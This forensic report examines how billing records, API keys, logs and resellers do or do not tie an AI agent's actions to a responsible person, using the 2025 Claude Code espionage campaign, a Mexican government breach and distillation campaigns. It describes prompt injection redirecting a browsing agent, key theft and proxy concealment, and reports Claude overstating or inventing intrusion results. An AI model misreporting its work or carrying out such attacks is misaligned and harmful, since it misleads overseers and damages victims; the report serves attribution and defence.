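# Billing records and API keys as evidence of who is responsible for an AI agent's actions

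## What records a model-driven agent leaves, and who holds them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries it out. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines it as a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools such as web browsers or code executors, and runs in a loop to make one decision after another. The model usually runs elsewhere, on the machines of a provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells access to it over the internet. Each request the agent sends includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge.

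A provider that sells access to a model through API keys logs each request with its time, key, account and network address, and sometimes the input and output text. Its billing records show how much usage it charged to an account, who paid and how.

These records matter as evidence because agents sometimes do harm, by breaking into a network, harassing someone or running up costs on somebody else's server, and the victims rarely see who was responsible. Attribution means linking such an action to the operator, the person or organisation that started the agent and controls its instructions and tools. The account holder, whose name is on the account with the provider, is often but not always the operator.

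### How an agent calls a hosted model

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a price-monitoring agent whose operator misconfigures it, so that it overwhelms another company's servers. Suppose the other company is an online shop.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange between such an agent and its model. The operator's software sends the provider a request containing the task and a list of tools the model may call, such as one that fetches web pages. The model cannot fetch a page itself, so it replies with a structured message containing the tool's name and arguments, here the address of a product page. The reply also includes a stop reason, which shows that the model is waiting for a tool. The operator's software fetches the page and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the page. This cycle repeats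 until a reply has a different stop reason.

Each fetch therefore falls between two entries in the provider's log, the reply that contained the tool call and the request that returned the result. If the provider stores the text, it can read both. It cannot see the fetch itself, which left from the operator's machine, so it relies on the operator's software to report what came back. The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of actions, because one tool call may start a script that sends the shop a million requests without calling the model again.

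Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and a single request can set off several searches before the operator's software gets a reply. For those tools, Anthropic holds a record of the action as well as of the account. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that its customers define and run themselves.

### From the overloaded server to a person

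Getting from the shop's overloaded server to someone who must answer for it takes six steps.

| Step | Supporting record | Who holds it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action to model session | Server and network logs on one side, session text and times on the other | Victim and cloud host; provider | The two sides share no identifier; the provider has already deleted its log |
| Session to API key | Provider log | Provider, or a reseller that called the model for its customer | A reseller sends many customers' requests under its own key |
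| Key to account | The provider's register of keys | Provider | Little, short of a fault in the provider's systems |
| Account to payer | Billing record, card or bank transfer | Provider and bank | A reseller pays, or a thief uses someone else's card |
| Payer to natural person | Bank's customer file, employer's staff and login records | Bank, employer | One company pays for many people; several people share a key |
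| Person to legal responsibility | Instructions, agent settings, contracts | Operator, employer | Someone stole the key, or an outsider's text redirected the agent |

The network address in the shop's log can provide a more direct way to trace the agent. If the address belongs to a cloud host, a company that rents out computers, the host can look up which customer was renting that machine at the time, without any records from the model provider. If the agent's traffic passes through a proxy, a server that forwards requests and hides their origin, the address may lead only to the proxy. The model session is then the better lead, because the agent still has to present a working key to the model provider.

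### Actions without accounts, accounts without actions

The shop has the requests, their times and their source addresses, but it cannot tell from them which provider's model sent the flood, let alone which session or account. The provider has the sessions and the accounts, but it sees only what crosses its own interface, and a complaint about a flooded shop gives it no efficient way to find one session among all those running at that minute. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, and attribution came only when the two investigations connected. They propose placing a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where the agent will read it, so that the provider can search its logs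 for that content.

The gap is sometimes narrower than the paper suggests. In its model of the problem, the provider's log records text, time, session and account, but no network address. If the provider also logs addresses, and an agent floods the shop and calls its model from the same machine with no proxy on either path, the same address will appear in both logs at about the same time, and an ordinary search would match the entries. The shop would still have to guess the right provider, and the provider would have to agree to look.

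Chocron and colleagues also concede that human attackers leave the same split, and that investigators can bridge it in any single case with platform records, financial trails and legal process. "The problem is throughput, not feasibility," they write. They define attribution as reaching the operator, but their model assumes that the operator holds the account. Their method identifies an account without showing that the person behind it is the operator.

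Only the operator's own machine is likely to hold both a record of the agent's actions and the API key it used. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to a model. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. One file held the provider credentials, including API keys. The session transcripts held the user's messages, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and cost of each reply. Other entries showed which provider and model the agent was using. An investigator who seizes such a machine in time can match a request in the shop's log to a tool call, and the tool call to a key.

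OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, but when a user deletes a session, it only renames the file and leaves it on the disk. The operator can also edit the files. In *InterSAGE*, a proposal for signed agent identities, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute deniability to audit logs that can be altered and action records that have no cryptographic signature. Gruber and Hilgert propose checking for tool calls that appear in the runtime logs but not in the transcript, which would suggest tampering. This check only works for about a day, until the logs are deleted.

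Agents could keep better records with little delay. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that vets actions before they run and keeps tamper-evident records of them. It also reports that investigators could partly recover information about responsibility even when the usual logs were missing. A careful company might well install such a system, but a criminal has no reason to.

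Outsiders rarely see any of this material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive information such as an agent's written reasoning. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. Investigators could then get the evidence without it being made public.

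### What a matching key proves

Once someone has found the session, the account is easy to identify, because the request carried an API key and the provider knows which account it issued that key to. Identifying the account does not establish who sent the request.

Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, an internet standard for access to web services, describe a "bearer token" as one that any party who has it can use, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. An API key works in much the same way. It proves that the sender had the secret, but a copy works as well as the original and leaves a log entry that looks the same. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* notes that a compromised key lets another person draw on the account without the holder's consent. Developers commonly leak keys by publishing code that contains them.

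Several people may use one key because a team shares it, not only because someone stole it. A team may put a single key into a shared configuration file, or run twenty agents on it. Every request then carries the same key and account, and requests from one office connection also carry the same network address. Unless the text of a request reveals who sent it, nothing in the log distinguishes the team's members from each other or from their agents. OpenAI forbids sharing keys and advises a separate one for every team member, but people still share them. Lu, Johnson and Kumar, in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, quote a security engineer at the freight company Flexport, who found that shared keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service".

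That quotation comes from an announcement by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, of a product that attaches a verified login to each request, so the claim deserves some skepticism. But OpenAI's enforcement rules also support it. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose traffic looks enough like hacking may lose access to certain models for all its users, including innocent ones. If the organisation labels each request with an identifier for the end user, OpenAI can instead suspend only the user whose requests look suspicious.

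These labels help identify a user but don't give a name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require them, and asks developers to send a hash of the username or email address, a scrambled string that stays the same for the same user. OpenAI can then see that one user sent forty requests, but it has to ask the developer who that user is. It also has to trust that the developer applied the labels honestly.

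A reseller buys or gathers model access and sells it on, so the provider deals with the reseller instead of the end user, and the reseller becomes another holder of records. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* states that when a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed one and never the raw value. All requests without a user label share a single identity for the whole customer account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes labels for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that likewise distinguish end users without identifying them. An investigator who gets the provider's log in such a case finds a code and must ask the intermediary whose it is.

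Account holders can make their API keys better evidence of who sent a request. OpenAI lets them restrict access to a list of network addresses and rejects requests from any other address, even those with a valid key. A logged request then shows that the sender was on an approved network, though the sender could still be a colleague or an intruder on that network. Account holders can also replace long-lived keys with short-lived tokens, so that a stolen copy works for less time.

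### Who paid, and who must answer

Usage records are more detailed than bills. With Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, an organisation can break down its usage by API key and by minute, hour or day, and a query at one-minute resolution can cover a full day. An administrator who learns from the shop when the flood began can look for a key whose usage rose at the same time. Anthropic reports costs in less detail, grouping them by workspace (a subdivision of the account) or by a description of the service, and an earlier version of its documentation offered them only by the day. Someone with only that cost report might learn just that one department spent more on Tuesday.

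The payment leads to a bank or card company, which has usually checked its customer's identity and may be able to give the payer's real name even if somebody opened the API account under a false one. In a company, the payer may be a finance department that doesn't know about the agent, so investigators then have to check the company's own records of who had the key and who was logged in.

Finding a name does not by itself settle who is responsible. *The Attribution Gap* (Kolhe, 2026) points out that agents are not legal persons, so a court needs a human or a company to hold to account. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the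 information on its website. Attribution was easy in that case because the chatbot ran on the airline's own site, so nobody had to trace who operated it.

Harder disputes are about what the operator asked for. An attacker can plant an instruction on a web page, and a browsing agent that reads the page may start sending out private data. The key, account and payer then all correctly identify the operator, even though the operator never ordered this. Gruber and Hilgert propose that investigators classify each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. They call this step interpretation, as distinct from recovering evidence, and their findings show why recovered records need interpreting. OpenClaw can hand parts of a task to subagents, and a subagent's transcript labels the main agent's orders "user", as if a person had typed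 them.

### Weighing a match

How much a matching key or address is worth depends on what else could have produced it. Forensic scientists express this with a likelihood ratio, and UK government guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, treats the ratio as the typical form for conclusions about two competing accounts of a case. The method is to ask how probable the evidence would be under each account and divide one figure by the other. Bayes' rule then gives

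$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

where the prior odds compare the two accounts before the evidence and the posterior odds compare them after it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70% of abusive traffic comes from account holders and 30% from people using stolen keys. The provider then finds that some abusive requests carried a particular holder's key. The log would show that key whether the holder or a thief sent the requests, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the holder sent them stays at 70%. The match identifies one account out of perhaps millions, but it doesn't help the provider tell whether the holder or a thief was using it.

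Suppose the requests also came from the holder's usual network address. This happens 90% of the time when the holder is the sender and 5% of the time when a thief is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds that the holder sent the requests rise to 2.33 × 18 = 42, a probability of 42/43, or about 98%. If the address had not matched, the ratio would have been 0.10 / 0.95, and the probability would have dropped to about 20%.

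This result depends on the 5%, which is based on the assumption that thieves work from somewhere else. A thief who has taken over the holder's machine sends requests from the holder's address as often as the holder does, so the ratio becomes 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 and the figure returns to 70%.

In practice an investigator will not know which kind of thief to expect. If one in five thieves works from the holder's machine, the address matches in 22% of thefts, the ratio falls to about 4.1, and the probability is about 91%. Further matches of this kind can add little. Suppose the requests also came from the holder's usual software, with the same 90% and 5% match rates. Multiplying the ratios as though the matches were independent would give a probability over 97%, but the correct figure is about 92%, because a thief on the holder's machine is likely to match on both address and software.

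Vink's doctoral thesis, *Follow the trace* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), works through a fictional case with the same structure. Police trace illegal downloads by network address to a Mr X, who says someone else must have controlled his computer remotely. The address doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because both put the files on his computer. Vink looks instead for traces of Mr X's ordinary life, such as a payment from his bank account at 11:10, within the hour of the download. Vink assigns a probability of 0.9 to Mr X doing ordinary things on the computer if he was the downloader, and 0.05 if an intruder was. Vink also raises the prior probability that Mr X was the downloader from 0.5 to 0.7 if the computer was well protected. Vink warns against reusing these figures in other cases and considers the prior usually outside the digital expert's competence.

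This kind of trace is much weaker evidence when an agent is involved, because an agent runs whether or not its operator is at the keyboard, and so does malicious software that uses the holder's key in the background. A bank payment at 11:10 shows that the holder was probably at the computer, but that may be about as likely whether the holder's agent or malicious software was using the key. A jump in usage is ambiguous too. Cloudflare flags a session if it costs more than twice the 95th percentile of the account's previous 30 days and is among the most expensive 1% in the organisation. Lu and colleagues describe such jumps as often the first visible sign of a compromised credential or a malfunctioning agent. A thief is responsible if the credential was compromised, but the account holder may well be responsible if the agent malfunctioned.

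A stored instruction better distinguishes the key's holder from a thief. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcripts record the sender's name, handle and user number with messages received through the messaging service Telegram. If the order to do the harmful thing came from the holder's own Telegram account, a thief who had only the key is unlikely to have sent it.

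## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code accounts

Provider records should work best when attackers use their own accounts, because the key then does not lead to an innocent customer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in mid-September 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful. The report mentions no stolen keys or hijacked customer accounts, so the attackers probably used their own.

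The attackers posed as security testers, and each request looked legitimate by itself, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not say which signal triggered it or how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Because Anthropic started from its own log, it did not have to match a victim's complaint to a session.

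### What Anthropic could reconstruct

The people behind the campaign chose a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the extracted data by intelligence value. People approved the important steps, such as starting an exploit or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

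Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which numbered in the thousands at the peak, often several per second. Nobody types that fast, so the timestamps are good evidence that software was sending the requests. They are weaker evidence of how people and software divided the work, because planning that the attackers did outside Claude would not appear in the log.

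Outsiders cannot check even the simpler figures, such as the request speed, because they don't have the log. Anthropic first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second in a shorter post with the same title, then corrected it the next day.

The log also contains false statements by Claude, which often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as when it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Claude's report of a successful login is therefore weak evidence of a break-in. The tool result sent back by the operator's software is better evidence, and the victim's own server log is better still. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but does not explain how.

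Claude also wrote structured notes on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. The attackers used these notes to resume work and pass it between operators. A provider that stores session text would therefore have a running history of the intrusion. But Anthropic found signs that the attackers had given other teams continuing access, and anything those teams did without Claude would not appear in Anthropic's records.

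### The accounts, the group and the state

Anthropic concluded that these accounts carried out the attacks, that one group ran the accounts, and that the Chinese state backed the group.

The link between the accounts and the attacks is the best supported, because the commands and their reported results passed through the accounts' sessions. Anthropic published a description of each phase of the attack, but the public can't verify the link because Anthropic withheld the session text, the number of accounts, their network addresses, and any details of who registered them or how they paid. A victim that Anthropic warned could at least compare what Anthropic told it with its own server logs.

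Anthropic published less evidence that a single group was involved. It describes a custom-built attack framework, several coordinated intrusions at once, and notes that let one operator take over from another, but it does not say what linked the accounts. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives some idea of the evidence it uses to make such links. In one Chinese monitoring operation, it connected two sets of accounts through shared infrastructure. In another investigation, it found the same commercial VPN exit, a server through which a privacy service's customers reach the internet, in two of three related cases. Many unrelated customers may use the same exit, so a match on one is much weaker evidence than a match on a server that one group rents for itself.

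A shared framework is also weaker evidence now than it was in 2025 because, as Anthropic notes, anyone can download public attack frameworks that reproduce much of the same design. An account can belong to a group without having done harm. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team building a military drone swarm, and eight of them did only ordinary freelance work.

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, and described it as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but published almost no evidence of the state's involvement. The targets would suit a state intelligence service, but they could also suit a contractor or a criminal who sells stolen data. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

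Anthropic has since weakened one possible argument for state backing, writing in its 2026 report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation" because AI gives individuals abilities that once required a state's resources. The same report calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than "high confidence" but may just be looser wording. It also describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations and ran teams of agents in parallel. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, but a victim who saw only the attacks could easily have taken the group for a government unit.

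Anthropic did not name any individual involved in the 2025 campaign, and its reports mention no arrests or charges. It refers to the group by its own label, GTG-1002.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained within days that they could not verify the report. CyberScoop reported that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it had "no indicators of compromise". Such indicators are traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that defenders had not received a single indicator "or attribution hint".

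If Anthropic had published indicators such as addresses and dates, companies could have searched their own logs for the same attackers, and researchers could have compared the addresses with those of known groups. Neither check would have shown who was paying or directing the operators. To assess that, outsiders would need Anthropic's reasons for believing the state was involved, and it gave none.

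Some critics also doubted that agents could carry out multi-step attacks without constant human help. Later cases have made that objection outdated, but the complaint about missing evidence still stands. In several of these cases, described in Anthropic's 2026 report, agents attacked multiple victims for hours or days with minimal supervision.

Anthropic said in the original report that it had shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the report. Anthropic has come closest to answering publicly by changing its practice. Its 2026 report lists the attackers' network addresses, domains or malware for several operations, but not for the 2025 campaign.

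### The intrusion into Mexican government bodies

A few months later, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, citing a technical report by Gambit Security, an Israeli startup. The attacker reached about 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority alone, and used AI to generate about 75% of the remote commands.

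Anthropic found the espionage campaign in its own logs, but an outsider, Gambit, was the first to find the conversations behind an attack on the Mexican government. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that Gambit discovered the attack because the attacker's conversation logs with Claude were accessible online. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* says that Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic's systems had handled the same conversations, so a provider can have the evidence of an attack without recognising it in time.

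Each provider could see only the requests to its own model. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that when Claude stopped helping, the attacker turned to ChatGPT for advice on moving deeper into the network and organising stolen credentials. Anthropic would have seen a refusal but not the attacker's next questions, while OpenAI would have seen questions about a network that somebody had already entered. Gambit recovered material showing that both models were used, but it did not have the providers' account registers. A full reconstruction would need records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Gambit.

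The public reports seem to conflict. gu-log's *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026), a blog post, relays OpenAI's statement that its tools refused to comply and that it banned the accounts, but Gambit describes extensive use of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the operation. OpenAI and Gambit may have been describing different requests, but only the session text could show whether they were.

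Several of the supposed victims also denied that anyone had broken in. According to gu-log, the tax authority reviewed its logs and found no evidence of a breach, and the national electoral institute found no unauthorised access. These findings may be weak evidence. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that, in a transcript Gambit supplied to reporters, Claude objected to instructions to delete logs and command history. If the attacker did delete them, the transcripts could be better evidence of the intrusion than the victims' own records. The transcripts would still need outside support, such as a sample of the stolen data, because Claude tends to overstate its successes.

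Nobody has publicly identified the operator, and even the number of people involved is uncertain. Most reports cite Gambit and describe one attacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, also citing Gambit, attributes the attack to "a small group of individuals". Conversation logs cannot easily settle this, because several people can type into the same account. Anthropic and OpenAI may have registration or payment details that would help, but investigators would need the companies' cooperation or a legal demand to get them.

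### What providers cite when they name an actor

Providers routinely ban accounts without knowing who is behind them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Naming an actor requires different evidence, and much of what providers cite in their 2026 threat reports comes from what users typed or uploaded.

Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude their cities, institutions and jobs. Their document footers had their institutions' branding, and public sources confirmed some of their roles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia, some of whom asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

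Users also lie about themselves. The 2025 attackers claimed to work for security firms, and a user drafting specifications for a Chinese anti-torpedo system posed as an American defence manufacturer. Anthropic did not believe either claim. A user's statement is more convincing if it is damaging to the user or if someone else can confirm it. In the case of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic a tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

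Language and working hours can suggest which country a group works in, but they rarely identify its employer. OpenAI concluded that one group posing as a Hong Kong consultancy was probably in mainland China, because its members wrote in Simplified Chinese and worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) links another group to Chinese state interests, partly because the group used police terminology in its prompts, but OpenAI says it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". A police officer and a private contractor writing for the police might use the same terms.

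Anthropic states its confidence in some of its conclusions. It has high confidence that UAE officials were behind one influence operation, medium confidence that a contractor ran a Chinese monitoring system, and low confidence that another contractor was recruiting Uyghurs in Syria for Chinese state security. It doesn't attach probabilities to these levels, so readers cannot tell how often to expect a "high confidence" attribution to be wrong.

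Neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's June report cites a payment for model access as grounds for naming anyone. Anthropic found that the actor in the UAE operation had funded a network of social media accounts, but this was not a payment to Anthropic. Nor was the state funding that the Russian drone team claimed to have, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic discusses payments for Claude only as examples of concealment, such as the virtual and stolen cards behind accounts that Chinese AI companies used to copy Claude's abilities.

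The companies may still use billing records. Anthropic says that "account telemetry" helped it link one operation to an Iranian official, and that "account-level metadata" helped connect another user to Chinese military research. Either term could include payment details, but readers cannot tell how much those details contributed. A company may have privacy or security reasons for not publishing them.

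Some accounts have no payment to trace. One Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts registered across 16 single-user organisations. In other cases, the payment traces to a victim whose API key was stolen. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the requests with the legitimate owners' traffic.

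## Mass use of Claude through resellers and fraudulent accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities in bulk. Although no agent attacked anyone, the case is useful because it is one of the largest published attributions based on a provider's own records, and because Anthropic made the attribution even though the account holders had given false details.

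Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three Chinese companies could not have opened accounts in their own names.

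| Company | Exchanges | Signs that the accounts acted together | Evidence of who was behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | None described; Anthropic says the variety of account types hid the coordination | Request metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
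| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, dates matching the company's public product roadmap |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It also cited matching network addresses and, "in some cases", reports from other companies that had seen the same actors, but it did not say which cases.

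### Grouping accounts and naming companies

Payment methods appear only in the evidence against DeepSeek, where they helped show that the accounts were connected. If forty accounts under different names use one card, the same person or company is probably paying for them. But the provider has only a card number and whatever name the customer entered, and the cardholder may be a reseller.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two accounts run by the same buyer share a card 30% of the time, and two unrelated accounts do so once in 10,000. A shared card then multiplies the odds of a common buyer by 3,000. But it barely helps determine whether that buyer is DeepSeek or a reseller with DeepSeek among its customers. Either might put many accounts on one card, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

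Coordinated timing has the same weakness. Anthropic interpreted DeepSeek's synchronised traffic as load balancing, which spreads requests over many accounts so that more requests get through. Resellers routinely do this for their customers.

Different cards don't prove that there are different buyers, either. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used, which were paid for with virtual cards. These are card numbers issued without a physical card, and one customer can hold many of them. The card company might be able to link the numbers to each other, but the AI provider would see thousands of apparently separate payers.

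The names came mainly from request metadata, meaning information about a request other than its main text. Anthropic does not say which metadata it used. A work email address would be strong evidence, much stronger than a username resembling an employee's. Even a work address would show only that somebody at Moonshot used Claude, and a senior developer might well try a competitor's product out of curiosity.

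Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of a single prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. That looks more like collecting training data than curiosity. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 3.4 million exchanges it attributes to Moonshot contained metadata pointing to Moonshot's staff, and how many it included because they resembled the others. The total could therefore be badly wrong even if Anthropic is right that Moonshot was involved.

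The product dates in the MiniMax case are harder to weigh. Many ordinary customers also switch to a new Claude model on the day it comes out, so the campaign's quick switch suggests central control of the traffic but doesn't point to MiniMax. A match with MiniMax's product roadmap is more specific, but AI companies release models so often that some match is easy to find. The match would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had named MiniMax first and the release had then followed on schedule. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model, but it has not published when it made each link.

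The content of the requests could also help narrow down who sent them. Some requests in the DeepSeek traffic were for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Any developer preparing a model for the Chinese market would want such answers, so these requests alone don't identify which developer sent them.

### What a reseller does to the log

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a proposal for securing services that pass on model requests, describes how these services usually work. The customer sends a request with a key issued by the service. The service checks the key, picks a provider account from its own pool, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then returns the answer and records the usage in its own books. The provider therefore logs the account's key and the reseller's network address, but nothing that identifies the customer.

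Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. In such a network, one customer's requests may be spread across hundreds of accounts, and a single account may contain requests from many customers. Investigators normally use the account to tell which requests belong together, but here Anthropic had to sort them by content and metadata.

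Anthropic does not say whether these 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000 in its headline figure. If they are, most of the accounts belonged to a reseller, and readers can learn little from the total about how many accounts the three companies controlled.

A smaller case from the September report shows how easily an investigator could blame the wrong person. An account opened with a randomly generated email address exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In one set of messages, a user drafted a grant application for research on pox viruses. The account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, though it looked as if it might belong to the researcher. The application was about an hour's work by one of those customers. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned group of fake accounts had also used, which connected the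 account to other accounts but did not identify the researcher.

People also run harmful agents through these services. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run Claude as thousands of fake people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to users who had been told that everyone on the apps was human. Anthropic still traced the operation to the studio, and some of the accounts it banned were held directly by the studio's employees.

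Legitimate businesses can leave similar logs. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of resellers that pool keys, notes that OpenAI's 2026 terms forbid customers to resell accounts or sell keys but allow them to build products on the API for their own users. An ordinary app may therefore send thousands of people's requests under one key. Unlike a reseller that pools keys, the app's owner has usually given the provider a real name, so an investigator has someone to ask.

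### When the sender is not the author

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so counting everything those accounts sent would have overstated Alibaba's total. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the companies' traffic.

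Anthropic also found that Moonshot had been forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, but received Claude's answers. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers using coding tools.

Suppose someone runs an agent on Kimi and the agent breaks into a company's network. If Moonshot forwarded the requests to Anthropic, Anthropic's log has the session under an account with a false name in Singapore. The victim has no reason to ask Anthropic for the record, and the operator doesn't know that Anthropic has it. Anthropic might correctly trace the account to Moonshot and still have the wrong party for the break-in.

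Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own models, then replayed them to Claude to produce training data, in more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts. Those requests contained the names and contact details of hundreds of people who had never sent anything to Claude. Providers often identify users by what they type, as in the Iranian and Cambodian cases, but a name in a replayed conversation identifies someone other than the sender.

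Sometimes a company benefits from Claude's outputs without sending any requests itself. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' traffic. From its log, Anthropic could identify who made the original requests, or at least which reseller forwarded them, but not who later bought the text.

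According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but a reseller might also choose those models because customers in China cannot easily get them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't name the shell company or give the evidence connecting it to MiniMax. If the connection is real, an investigator seeking the reseller's customer records would have to request them from MiniMax itself.

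### Studies of unofficial resellers

A reseller's records might still connect an agent's actions to the customer responsible if the reseller were identifiable, logged usage honestly and stayed in business. Researchers have tested some of these conditions.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for resellers in published research code. They began with 2,113 papers with released code from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called a commercial language model, 21 of which sent requests to an unofficial reseller. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects using the same reseller addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new resellers. By December 2025 they had found 17 resellers, which 187 papers had used.

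Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 resellers. Only one had a valid company registration, and sellers of this kind typically take payment through a personal Alipay or WeChat account. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, and their customer records may have been lost. These figures come from services popular with academics, many of them in China, and services that cater to criminals are unlikely to be more open.

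Zhang and colleagues also tested whether customers got the model they paid for. They sent prompts to 24 endpoints (a reseller's address for a particular model) at three of the services and compared the style of the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. The test is probabilistic, but a failure suggests that the reseller may have substituted another model. In that case, a customer could honestly tell investigators that an agent ran on GPT-5 even though OpenAI had no record of it.

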